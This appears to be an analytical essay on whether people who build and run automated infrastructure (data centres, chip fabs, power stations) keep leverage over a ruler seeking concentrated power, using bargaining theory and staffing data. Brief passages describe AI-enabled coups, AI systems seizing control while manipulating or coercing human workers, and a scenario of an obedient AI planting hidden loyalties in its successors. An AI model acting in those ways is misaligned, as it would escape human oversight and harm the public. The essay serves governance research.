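# One-time and ongoing dependence on people in an automated power base

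## Two kinds of dependence on people: building and running

Rulers depend on soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, on officials to administer them, and on a much larger workforce to produce the goods and pay the taxes that support the soldiers and officials. Researchers in AI governance have asked what would happen if AI systems and robots did this work instead. A ruler with a machine workforce would have less reason to care whether people agreed. But the machines also depend on people. Construction crews build the data centres and power plants, engineers design the chips and robots, and technicians keep all of it working. How much influence these people have over the ruler, and for how long, depends a good deal on whether the ruler needs them once or continually.

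### The premise that power rests on cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, sets out this premise. It argues that even dictators rely on others. They need personnel for military force, civil servants for government action and a broad workforce for economic output, and these needs spread power through society. AI that surpassed top human experts and could control robots able to do the work of soldiers and manual labourers would remove this constraint, because a leader could replace people with systems loyal to one person.

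Two other works share this premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about a slow loss of human influence over institutions, says states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. It treats universal schooling and broad political participation as responses to that need, and adds that even totalitarian states must have people to staff their security apparatus. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length argument about automated institutions, puts the premise most bluntly, saying that an institution will fail if its people choose to leave. That is too strong, because institutions routinely survive losing staff. Whether one fails depends on who leaves, how many leave at once, and how quickly others can do their work.

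In episode 46 of the interview podcast AXRP, Davidson described officers in Ghana who took power in a coup but ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government after dissatisfaction spread through various parts of society. He said the new rulers needed the rest of society to go along for the country to function, and that sufficiently powerful AI might replace those who would not. His short account does not separate the effect of withheld work from that of unpopularity, but it does show that taking power and using it can require very different numbers of people. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. Governing afterwards required the daily cooperation of many more people.

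If machines did everything, there would be no need to distinguish these two kinds of dependence. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that if all economic and military activity were automated, people would have no valuable labour to withhold, and strikes and uprisings would lose their force. This conclusion depends largely on automation being complete. Forethought expects that full automation "won't happen overnight", though it does expect significant automation even in the most important institutions. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, foresees an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still do some tasks, but nobody knows quite how irreplaceable those people are.

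During such a period, the number of remaining workers would be a poor guide to their power. Suppose an army has automated 95 per cent of its posts. It depends heavily on the remaining 5 per cent if only they can repair its drones, but hardly at all if a newcomer could learn their work in a week. How often workers are needed also matters. People needed every day are in a different position from people needed once in twenty years, even if both are indispensable when they are needed.

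80,000 Hours gives an example of each kind of dependence, though it uses both to show that large undertakings have needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run. 80,000 Hours argues that the leaders of both had to persuade many people that the undertaking was good, or at least acceptable, and that future leaders with an AI workforce would not have to. The Manhattan Project needed its staff to build something that did not yet exist, so a physicist could slow the work by resigning before the first test, but resigning afterwards would not remove the bomb. Amazon needs warehouse staff continuously, because the parcels they packed last year do not help with today's deliveries.

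### One-time, ongoing and renewal dependencies

A *power base* is the means of production and enforcement that let a person or group impose decisions on others. Its *capital* is its durable equipment: data centres, power plants, robots, drones, chips, and the factories that make chips (*fabs*). *Builders* are the people who design, make or install capital, including engineers as well as construction workers. *Operators* are the people who run, supply, maintain and repair finished capital.

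The owner of a power base can depend on these people in three ways. A *one-time dependency* ends when a piece of capital is finished or the owner has acquired a stock of something. An *ongoing dependency* lasts as long as the capital is in use. A *renewal dependency* is a need for builders that returns when capital wears out or the owner must upgrade it. A single data centre can involve all three.

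| Task | Dependency | When the owner needs people | Effect if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring the foundations | One-time | Until the foundations are in place | Construction stops; a refusal after completion changes nothing |
| Repairing the cooling | Ongoing | For as long as the data centre runs | Output falls once failures use up the spare cooling capacity |
| Replacing the chips | Renewal | Whenever chips fail or fall too far behind | The old chips go on working, with declining or outdated output |

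The labels apply to tasks, not people. An electrician who wires the building in the spring and services its power supply in the autumn is first a builder and then an operator, and her influence over the owner changes with the job. The labels also depend on how much the power base includes. Pouring foundations is a one-time task for a single data centre, but an owner who opens a new data centre every few months needs foundation crews more or less permanently, and the crews keep whatever influence they have until the expansion stops.

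Cotra comes closest to this distinction in her description of "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves with no human work. Such a population would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace its infrastructure just to avoid powering down. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and put up buildings and power sources. Cotra thus separates keeping what exists from adding to it, and counts replacement as keeping. Replacement is better treated separately when asking who can still say no, because the owner needs the builders again after a period of doing without them.

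### What a stockpile changes

An owner can turn an ongoing need for a supplier into a one-time need by buying ahead. A data centre that uses 20 cooling pumps a year needs its pump supplier continually if it orders replacements as pumps fail. If the owner buys 100 in advance, the need ends on delivery and does not return for five years. In general, with *S* parts in store and *r* parts used per year, a supplier's refusal to sell has no effect on output for *S/r* years. The supplier regains influence only if the owner cannot find or create another source within that time, so a supplier that fills one very large order gives up much of its later influence.

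Stockpiles have limits because parts can deteriorate in storage, chips can become outdated, and someone still has to install the replacements. An owner can also install more cooling units at the outset than the building requires, so that several can fail before anyone has to come. This spare capacity shifts part of the dependence from operators to builders, who do the extra work once.

Data can also act as a stock. *A Binary Choice*, a LessWrong forum post that calls for a "Union of Humans", argues that AI's need for high-quality human-generated data gives people temporary leverage. The post is advocacy, and the size of the need is open to dispute. Suppliers of data are in a weaker position than suppliers of pumps, because training a model on a text does not use the text up and people could therefore withhold only new material.

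### Being needed and having leverage

Being needed does not by itself give people power. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold work, and it fails if the threat isn't believed or can't be carried out. A technician under guard, for example, may be indispensable but have little leverage. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems that seize power for themselves could keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks, and she mentions manipulation and coercion as ways of getting the work done. Her observation also applies to human rulers.

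The strength of a threat to stop work depends partly on two lengths of time. *Replacement time* is how long the owner takes to find substitutes, human or machine, for people who stop working. *Unattended running time* is how long the capital keeps producing useful output after its operators stop. If a plant can run unattended for a month and the owner can find new operators in a week, a walkout does the owner little harm. If the plant can run for only a week and finding new operators takes a month, it stands idle for about three weeks, which gives the operators bargaining power. *Tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have never written down, lengthens replacement time because newcomers can't get it from a manual.

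### The argument that builders lose their leverage

Forethought argues that coups are a danger, and 80,000 Hours argues that concentrated power is worth worrying about, but neither separates the need for builders from the need for operators in making its case. The argument below is therefore an inference from their general premise, and readers can accept the premise without accepting the inference.

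1. Builders can withhold their work only while the building is unfinished.
2. Finished capital needs fewer people than its construction did, or different people.
3. So the builders' leverage ends at completion.
4. If the owner can replace the operators as well, little leverage remains with anyone.

Forethought makes one similar claim, that even a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace all of them, including the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. Such a leader needs human supporters only during the seizure. The numbered argument extends this claim from political allies to the people who build and maintain the equipment.

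**Withholding work before completion.** Step 1 is close to a truism, since nobody can withhold a foundation that is already in the ground. How much leverage builders have before completion is doubtful, because they may be replaceable halfway through. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview on AI's future, describes superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones, as a stage on the way to robots that weld and build. If that worked, skilled builders would lose their leverage well before completion. This is conjecture about systems that do not exist, and bargaining theory and present disputes over AI construction are firmer tests of what builders can win and when.

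Builders might also use their leverage, while they still have it, to secure something that outlasts it. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, such an attempt fails. An AI company creates a system to replace its senior engineers, and some of them press for ethical constraints beyond obedience to the law. Management persuades the company that these constraints would hurt productivity, and the finished system later complies with unethical but legal instructions, which could include planting hidden loyalties in its successors. If the engineers had won during the design stage, the constraints would have stayed in the system after they left, at least until someone removed them.

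Builders are also a check without bargaining, because they can reveal what is being built. Building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, so Forethought concludes that secrecy is virtually impossible. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* makes a similar point about AI research, where fewer human participants would mean fewer whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. Builders can still reveal what they built after it is finished, but the owner will already have it.

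**Fewer people, or different ones.** The claims in step 2 have different consequences and need separate evidence, which staffing records for construction sites and working plants can supply. A small crew is not necessarily weak. If thousands of people build a plant and thirty keep it running, each of the thirty may matter more than any of the builders did, and thirty people can agree on a common course more easily than thousands. Automation also does not always eliminate the operators' role. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk, one speaker recalls robots whose hardware worked without any great breakthrough. The speaker says the business was not very profitable, partly because of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and the human labour needed to maintain them.

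Tacit knowledge can make building and running depend on the same people. If only the engineers who installed a machine understand its faults, they are still needed once it is running, though under another job title.

**The end of leverage at completion.** Step 3 follows without qualification only if the capital never wears out and its owner never wants more of it. Otherwise, the builders lose their leverage when the work is finished but may regain it when the capital needs replacing or expanding. How long that takes depends partly on how long the equipment lasts, which differs greatly between chips, pumps and concrete. It also depends on competition, since an owner with rival states or companies may have to upgrade long before anything breaks. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility of a single global hegemon with no external threats. Such an owner would face much less pressure to upgrade.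 Before builders are needed again, the owner may also have time to train other people or build machines to do the renewal, in which case the original builders may not regain their leverage.

**Replacing the operators.** The argument depends heavily on the condition in step 4. Walkouts by skilled staff are the best historical evidence, because they show how long equipment ran without its usual operators and how soon employers found others. Most of the replacements were people, who could also strike. Replacing operators with machines would be a more lasting change. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd, from January 2025, that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could fall below $1 with larger production. Forethought acknowledges that robots able to match people at all tasks would take significant technical progress. A low hourly cost helps the owner little if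 the robots cannot make the repair needed to restart the plant, or if they need human technicians themselves.

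## What bargaining theory predicts before and after construction

Builders may lose their leverage once construction is complete. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, asking what happens to a bargain after one side has delivered what the other wanted. The theory of the obsolescing bargain explains why a party that has finished its contribution loses bargaining power, while the theory of the hold-up problem explains why a party whose contribution must continue can gain it.

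### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before it invests, a mining company can choose among several countries and often has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers it favourable terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes, impose new conditions or seize the mine. Over time, high profits can also make the original terms look too generous, and local firms may learn enough to take over. Vernon thought that governments ask "What have you done for me lately?" after a company has arrived, as quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden's (2000) review of his books.

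A rich democracy can do the same. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea production several times, from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall, 1990, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*).

Builders are in much the same position as the mining company. They can withhold their work only until the project is finished, and afterwards they must rely on promises from an owner who no longer needs them. Unlike the company, which has invested its own money in the mine, construction workers have usually been paid throughout. At completion, they lose influence over how the owner uses the finished capital.

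The theory fits the seizures of mines and oilfields in the early 1970s much better than manufacturing. Eden and colleagues cite a study of Mexico by Bennett and Sharpe, who found that the government was strongest while foreign car makers were still trying to enter the country. The car makers then formed close ties with local suppliers and customers, and their bargaining power grew. Their promises of further technology also kept the government interested. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that bargains obsolesce very slowly in industries with changing technology and global integration, and that the investor's relative power may increase.

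Thomas and Worrall partly disagree with Kobrin. In their model, the host country's returns tend to rise over time in manufacturing too, so any force working against that rise would have to be especially strong. But the model holds technology constant, and Kobrin thinks changing technology protects the investor. Kobrin's conclusion is therefore the better guide to equipment that goes out of date quickly. If it also applies to workers, the people who pour a data centre's foundations should lose their leverage much as a mining company does, while the people who design its chips should keep theirs for as long as the owner wants better chips.

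### The hold-up problem

A hold-up can occur when someone has paid for equipment that is worth much more in one relationship than outside it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 towards the cost of the machine. Once the press is in place, the publisher can plead hard times and cut the payment almost to $3,500, the most any other customer would pay. The publisher then keeps nearly $2,000 a day that should have repaid the investment.

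The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't find another press by tomorrow loses heavily if this one stops, so the press owner can demand more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. They suggest this is because books are less urgent and a press anywhere in the country can print them. The danger of a hold-up thus depends on how much harm a delay does and how quickly a substitute can be found.

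The economist Oliver Williamson coined the term "fundamental transformation" for the change that occurs when two parties commit to each other. In a profile of Williamson published by UBS, his fellow Nobel laureate Oliver Hart explains it with the example of a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so the market is competitive at first. Once one company has built there, the mine and the plant each have few good alternatives to the other.

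Klein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to labour. A farmer has spent $300,000 growing peaches that are worth $400,000, and expects to pay another $45,000 for picking and $5,000 for transport, which would leave him $350,000 from the sale. At harvest the pickers form a union and demand $390,000. If they can keep other pickers out, the farmer does better to agree and keep $5,000 than to let the fruit rot. The pickers can do this only once, because a farmer who expects the same demand next year will not invest in another crop.

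Owners can anticipate this danger. Thomas and Worrall summarise a 1984 model by Grout in which workers and shareholders divide the returns only after the shareholders have paid for the capital. If the workers have any bargaining power, the shareholders invest too little. An owner determined to build a power base might instead choose equipment that needs fewer operators, even if it costs more.

### How completion shifts leverage

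Together, the two theories predict that completing a piece of capital ends the builders' leverage over it. Completion can also raise the operators' leverage, because the owner has now paid for equipment that may be worth little without the operators.

The hold-up problem also suggests that builders who are hard to replace have the most leverage late in the project, just before they lose it altogether. Before construction starts, the owner can cancel the project or hire someone else at little cost, but shortly before the end, the owner has paid most of the bill and has no output yet. Disputes involving turbine workers during the AI build-out offer a present-day test of how much builders can win while an order is unfinished.

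Once the equipment is finished, its operators' power depends partly on how hard they are to replace. Klein and colleagues see little scope for a hold-up over an oil tanker, which can serve many refiners, but more over a pipeline between particular oilfields and refineries. Workers' skills also vary in how specialized they are. An owner can replace an electrician who does standard work much more easily than an engineer who has spent years learning the faults of one fab. But the engineer's skills may be worth less to any other employer, which would let the owner hold down her pay. Klein and colleagues argue that unions can protect employees in her position, because a credible threat to strike makes it costly for the company to break its promises.

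### An illustrative model

This simple model illustrates how these quantities are related, using invented numbers rather than estimates for any real plant. Let *v* be the value of the capital's monthly output, *R* the replacement time in months, *U* the unattended running time in months, and *s* the share of output lost once the equipment can no longer run without its operators.

If builders stop work before completion, the owner must wait until substitutes arrive, so the builders can cost the owner

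*v* × *R*, once.

If operators stop work, nothing happens until the unattended running time is over. They can cost the owner

*v* × *s* × max(0, *R* − *U*), each time they can make the threat again.

The term max(0, *R* − *U*) means the loss is zero if replacements arrive before output starts to fall. The table uses output worth $10 million a month.

| Who stops work | *s* | *R* | *U* | Cost to the owner |
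|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | – | 12 months | – | 10 × 12 = $120 million, once |
| Operators who are slow to replace | 0.5 | 6 months | 2 months | 10 × 0.5 × 4 = $20 million, repeatedly |
| The same operators after the owner has trained substitutes | 0.5 | 1 month | 2 months | $0 |
| Operators of equipment that stops at once | 1 | 12 months | 0 months | 10 × 1 × 12 = $120 million, repeatedly |

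In the second row, a single walkout by the operators costs the owner a sixth of what the builders could have. But the operators may still be there next year, and after six such threats they could have cost the owner as much. In the last row, each walkout costs the owner as much as the builders could have. Completing construction can therefore greatly reduce workers' leverage over the owner or not reduce it at all, depending on how the equipment behaves unattended.

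The third row matters most for the argument about automation. The plant still needs the operators' jobs done and would lose half its output if nobody did them. Yet a walkout would not reduce output, because substitutes would arrive a month before output began to fall. Operators have no leverage once *R* falls below *U*, which can happen well before full automation. The owner can shorten *R* by training a reserve crew or writing down tacit knowledge, and can lengthen *U* with spare parts and backup equipment. Automation elsewhere in the economy may also help if it puts many technicians out of work, because the owner could hire them as substitutes and would not need robots to end a walkout.

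As with the mostly automated army, replacing most of the operators does not necessarily weaken those who remain. If half the plant would stop without a repair that the last operator does, *s* is still 0.5. If her skill is rare, *R* may have risen, because the owner no longer employs anyone who could learn it by working alongside her.

The formula for builders may overstate their leverage, because a plant that opens a year late may also close a year late, so that the owner only postpones a year's output. But an owner racing a rival might lose far more than a year's output from the same delay, and the formula would then understate the builders' leverage. The formula for operators treats *s* as constant, although in a real plant faults would probably accumulate and the loss would grow. Neither formula gives the size of the concession that workers would win. An owner threatened with a loss of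 $20 million might pay up to that amount to avoid it, but would probably refuse a demand to give up political control.

Repeated threats also give the owner a reason to remove their cause. An owner who expects to lose $20 million a year for ten years can justify spending up to $200 million, ignoring interest, to bring *R* below *U*. Klein and colleagues describe how companies that fear a hold-up protect themselves in similar ways, by keeping standby facilities, holding larger stocks and avoiding equipment that ties them to one partner. Operators who use their leverage often may therefore lose it sooner than those who seldom do. Estimating how soon requires evidence from outside the formula, such as the measured running times of real equipment and the replacement times that employers faced at Suez and in Venezuela.

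### Whether workers can carry out the threat

The model treats builders or operators as a single party that can stop work at will, which is a strong assumption. In the peach orchard, the union's demand succeeds only if the union can exclude other pickers, because a single picker who walks away costs the farmer almost nothing.

Builders would find it especially hard to coordinate. A data centre's chips, turbines and foundations come from different companies, often in different countries, and many of the people who make them never meet. Anyone who refused would face the consequences personally, even though everyone would share any benefit. If a tenth of the builders refuse, the owner may be able to spread their tasks among the rest, in which case *R* for that tenth is close to zero even if *R* for the whole workforce is a year. This objection is weaker for a small crew of operators on one site,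 who can also see whether anyone has broken an agreement to stop.

Stopping work also costs the workers their pay. If 1,000 builders earn $10,000 a month each, a twelve-month stoppage would cost them $120 million in wages, as much as it costs the owner in the table. Builders with general skills can often reduce this loss by finding other jobs, but they are also easier to replace. A worker whose knowledge is specific to one site can make a stronger threat to stop work, but would have more trouble finding another job if she did.

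Workers must also know what they are building. The same data centre can run hospital records or direct a drone fleet, and its electricians may have no reason to suspect one use more than the other. Builders have their leverage before completion, but the clearest evidence of the owner's intentions may come only once the equipment is in use. Operators have an advantage because they are still at work then, though it is limited if they can see the machines running but not what the software is doing.

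Finally, workers' leverage depends on their being free to refuse. Klein and colleagues observe that a company can solve a hold-up over a machine by buying the machine, but laws against slavery prevent it from buying a person, so it must rely on contracts. A ruler who controls the courts and the police may not face that restriction. Force works better when the work is easy to monitor. A guard can see whether a labourer is digging, but it is much harder to see whether an engineer has looked carefully for the cause of a fault. Klein and colleagues recognise that an employee with special knowledge of a machine can cheat its owner over maintenance. Coercion can therefore take away most of the leverage of people doing simple, visible work, while experts may keep some of theirs.

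An owner can also pay people not to stop working. Klein and colleagues describe a premium above the normal rate that the recipient loses on breaking the agreement. It works if the present value of all the future premiums exceeds what the recipient could gain by reneging. This suits operators better than builders, because operators expect to stay for years, while a builder in the last month of a project has little future pay at stake. The owner can hold back a large bonus until completion, but then the builders must trust the owner to pay it. High pay is less likely to keep people working if they object to the project itself. An engineer who thinks the project will end elections may want something that money can't replace.

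### Leverage that people expect to lose

People who know their leverage is temporary have a reason to use it while they have it. But most of what they want lies in the future, when the owner will no longer need to give it to them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, study this difficulty in nineteenth-century Europe. Ruling elites facing unrest could have calmed it by redistributing money, but they extended the vote instead. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites did this because transfers today don't ensure transfers tomorrow, whereas voting rights change who will hold power and so commit the elite to continued redistribution. In their *Theory of Political Transitions*, the threat of revolution is greatest during crises and often soon passes. If the poor expect the elite to stop paying once the crisis is over, a temporary concession may not prevent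 a revolution.

The argument depends on the threat being temporary. If the poor could threaten revolution equally well every year, they could demand a new transfer every year and would have less need for a vote. Similarly, operators who can stop a plant at any time can respond to a broken promise by stopping it, while builders need to get something before completion that will still protect them afterwards.

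Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the formal model in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in The Journal of Politics, discussed the corrected proposition. The historical evidence is mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But it also quotes the objection that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Popular pressure can lead to lasting rights, but it often fails to, and the theory is better at explaining why elites might grant the vote instead of money than at predicting when they will concede anything.

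James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) describes a related problem. War is costly, he argues, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He finds essentially two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. They may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement. The commitment problem is severe when power is shifting. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

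Builders face such a shift on the day of completion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they could stop a project for good and that they value doing so at 60, after subtracting their own losses. The owner would willingly give them benefits worth 80 over the next ten years, and both sides would prefer that to cancellation. But only 30 of the 80 would reach the builders before completion. If they expect nothing afterwards, they compare 30 with 60 and stop the project. An owner who can't make a believable promise can therefore lose as well.

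This result holds only if the builders can stop the project permanently, or at least for a very long time. If the owner can replace them in a month, stopping achieves little, and they may as well take the 30. Fearon's states are also single actors with armies, whereas builders must first coordinate with one another. His theory is a good guide to what a small group of irreplaceable engineers might do, but not to how thousands of subcontracted workers would behave.

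Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's examples share one basic mechanism, which also operates when states bargain over things that affect their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Unfinished capital also affects future bargaining power. An engineer who helps build a robot that can install other robots makes a concession on that robot and also weakens the bargaining position of every later installer. A series of small agreements, each reasonable on its own, could leave the workers with nothing to bargain with.

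*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies the same reasoning to rivalry between states. It argues that Fearon's two mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. A threatened state can act on its fears with its own armed forces, whereas workers inside the leading state could usually only withhold their labour.

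### When concessions outlast the leverage that won them

The simplest lasting concession is one the owner delivers in full before completion. Builders who are paid each month don't need to trust the owner for last month's pay. But the money is safe only if the owner can't confiscate it later, and a ruler with a finished power base might be able to. Prompt payment also doesn't help people who mainly care about how the owner will treat them in ten years.

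A promise about the future can still hold if the owner expects to need the builders again. Thomas and Worrall call an agreement self-enforcing when the long-term benefits of keeping it exceed the short-term gain from breaking it. Foreign investors try to create this situation by building their projects in stages. Thomas and Worrall cite a Canadian tar-sands project that Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 and later resumed in six stages. One executive said the company wanted to be sure "the incentives are still there". Each unbuilt stage gave the authorities a reason to honour the terms of the stages already built.

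A renewal dependency can have the same effect without anyone planning it. The builders in the earlier example could cost the owner $120 million. If the owner will need them again in five years and discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, that future loss is worth about $75 million today, and the owner has reason to keep a promise that costs less. If the owner will not need them again for twenty years, the figure is only about $18 million. Both figures halve if the owner also sees an even chance that machines will be able to do the work by the time the need returns. Promises to people who renew short-lived chips should therefore be more reliable than promises to people who build long-lived structures, and both become less reliable as automation approaches.

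A known final date undermines the owner's promises to builders more than a distant one does. After the last renewal that requires people, the owner has no reason to keep those promises. The builders foresee this and won't trust any promise made at that renewal. The owner then gains nothing by keeping promises made at the previous renewal, since nobody will believe the next one anyway, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier renewal back to the present. Klein and colleagues describe this unravelling for contracts in general, and Thomas and Worrall say that a host country facing a final period would certainly expropriate. Real owners don't know when they will stop needing people, and that uncertainty gives them some reason to keep their word.

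Reputation can also restrain an owner if others are watching. Klein and colleagues consider a franchise company that might terminate all its franchisees once its chain has stopped growing. They know of no evidence that companies do this systematically, and they suggest this is partly because it would damage the brand's value. The restraint depends on the company wanting something from people in the future. A ruler who expects never to need another recruit, investor or ally would have much less reason to protect their reputation.

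Weak parties sometimes do better by allying with others who will keep their leverage. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, also American, received none. Eden and colleagues report that Theodore Moran, who studied the industry, attributed the difference to Kennecott's alliances inside Chile and abroad and Anaconda's failure to develop any inside the country. Builders might likewise seek an agreement that operators, customers or foreign governments would defend after completion. This would work only if those allies remained necessary to the owner and were willing to act.

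Outside enforcement can also fail because a penalty stops deterring once it has been fully imposed. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka for nationalising oil companies' distribution facilities. Thomas and Worrall report that the Sri Lankan government then took over nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities because, with the aid already gone, it had nothing further to lose.

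The vote appears to be the strongest of these concessions because it changes who makes later decisions, but it can be reversed. Acemoglu and Robinson mention many military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. In many countries, the extension of the vote may have lasted partly because rulers still needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to help cancel an election. If so, a right won by builders would be much safer where operators, soldiers or officials kept some leverage than under an owner who had replaced them all.

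## How many people it takes to build and to run the equipment

An owner who wants to do without operators would have to replace far more of them for some kinds of equipment than for others. Data centres and power stations need fewer people to run than to build, but a large chip factory can need more. A large data centre takes thousands of people to build and usually a few hundred to run, and the drop is similar for the newest American nuclear reactors. One planned campus of four chip fabs would eventually have twice as many operators as builders at the peak of construction.

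Most published figures are forecasts, which companies often make while seeking tax relief or subsidies. Counts of people actually at work are rarer.

### Data centres

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI, and estimates of its workforce vary widely. Quartz (2026) compares a peak of 4,000 construction workers with 57 permanent staff, or 70 builders for every operator. But 57 is a legal minimum, which the main developer, Lancium, accepted in return for a limit on the site's taxable value. Representatives of Oracle, a partner in the project, spoke of 9,000 construction jobs and 1,000 long-term ones, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). A journalist interviewed on the radio programme Texas Standard put the numbers at about 6,000 and 300.

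Abilene thus has 9, 20 or 70 builders per operator, depending on the source. The figures also differ in scope. Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that the city's development corporation expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone. As in Abilene, the legal minimum is a poor forecast of jobs at a site in New Mexico, where Oracle (2026) expects about 1,500 long-term jobs although its agreements require only 775.

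Counts from working data centres suggest that the lower estimates are often closer. Gizmodo, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its data centres in Texas. The company expected to have 791 employees and contractors in its Texas facilities by the end of 2026, and more than 2,892 jobs at the peak of building new ones. Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 builders at the peak of construction. George Mason University (2026) warns that people use the large construction figure and the small operating figure to support opposite claims, though both figures are correct.

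Comparing peak headcounts also makes operators seem less important than they are. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that each megawatt of data centre takes about five person-years of skilled work to build. At that rate, Abilene would take 6,000 person-years to build. A staff of 300 operators would do that much work in 20 years, and 1,000 would do it in six. Yet the owner would need only 300 or 1,000 people to cooperate at any one time, and a group that size would be much easier to pay well, watch or replace.

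Data centre operators work around the clock. Quartz lists engineers, cooling technicians, mechanics, security guards and control-room specialists, who watch the electrical and cooling systems, service the backup generators and deal with failures. A data centre would gradually lose its cooling without mechanics, but it would keep computing without guards unless someone broke in.

Builders and operators often have the same trades. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes electricians as critical from construction through long-term operations. But the operators are mostly different people, because builders tend to leave for the next project when a site is finished, taking their tacit knowledge of the site with them. A guest on Texas Standard expected the builders in Abilene to move on in this way.

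### Power stations

The drop in staff between building and running a nuclear power station is comparable to that at many data centres. Georgia Power had more than 9,000 construction workers on site at the peak of work on two new reactors at its Vogtle plant, the second of which came into service in 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy expected the pair to support 800 permanent jobs. That forecast is believable because GPB's *Vogtle Power Plant Employs Thousands*, an older report by Georgia's public broadcaster, put the number of people already running the plant at about 900, including mechanics, laboratory technicians and control-room staff. It also gave a figure of roughly 5,000 construction jobs, far below the eventual peak.

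Any data centre that relied on the reactors would also rely on these 800 people. The Department of Energy expects the two reactors to generate 17.2 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of almost 2 gigawatts. A data centre that drew 1.2 gigawatts continuously would use about 61 per cent of this output, equivalent to the work of about 490 staff. It could easily need more people to supply its electricity than to run its computers.

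A power station's staff have less leverage over a data centre on a large grid, because it can draw electricity from many stations and no single crew can shut it down. But *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, notes that some of the largest data centres generate their own power, because connecting large new sources to the grid can take more than five years. Their owners depend less on outside utilities but more on a small crew on site. In Abilene, the developer Crusoe plans to hire turbine plant operators alongside its data centre technicians.

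Solar power would come closer to a one-time dependency, because panels burn no fuel and have few moving parts, but it would take many more builders. Dwarkesh's essay estimates that laying out panels and batteries for a single 1-gigawatt data centre could take 30,000 people, though according to a footnote, simpler panels fixed to the ground might need only a few thousand. An owner worried about depending on operators could choose solar, but would first need the cooperation of a much larger construction workforce.

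### Chip fabs

Micron, an American maker of memory chips, plans four fabs on one campus in Clay, New York. The CHIPS Program Office, the federal office that administers chip subsidies, published the staffing plans in *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). About 4,200 builders would be on site each day for roughly six months at the peak of work on each fab. Each fab would then need at least 2,000 manufacturing employees.

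Micron would build the fabs one after another, so the number of builders would rise and fall while the number of operators kept growing. Micron planned to reach full production in 2045, when the campus would have 9,005 employees, including office staff, and about 300 construction workers. Micron has since delayed the first two fabs by two to three years, according to ConstructConnect, but the expected peak of 4,200 builders has not changed.

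Actual employment elsewhere suggests that Micron's figure isn't inflated, even though a company that wants subsidies has a reason to promise many jobs. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC employed 3,000 people at its first fab in Arizona, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). Its Arizona total has since passed 3,500, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, with a second fab built but not yet in volume production. For two fabs in Idaho, Micron promised 3,500 manufacturing and facility jobs, or 1,750 per fab, in figures published by the US standards agency NIST.

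Construction figures for TSMC are harder to use. CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024) projects more than 20,000 "unique accumulated construction jobs" for three fabs over five years. An accumulated total counts every new worker, including replacements for those who leave, so it can be several times the number on site at any moment.

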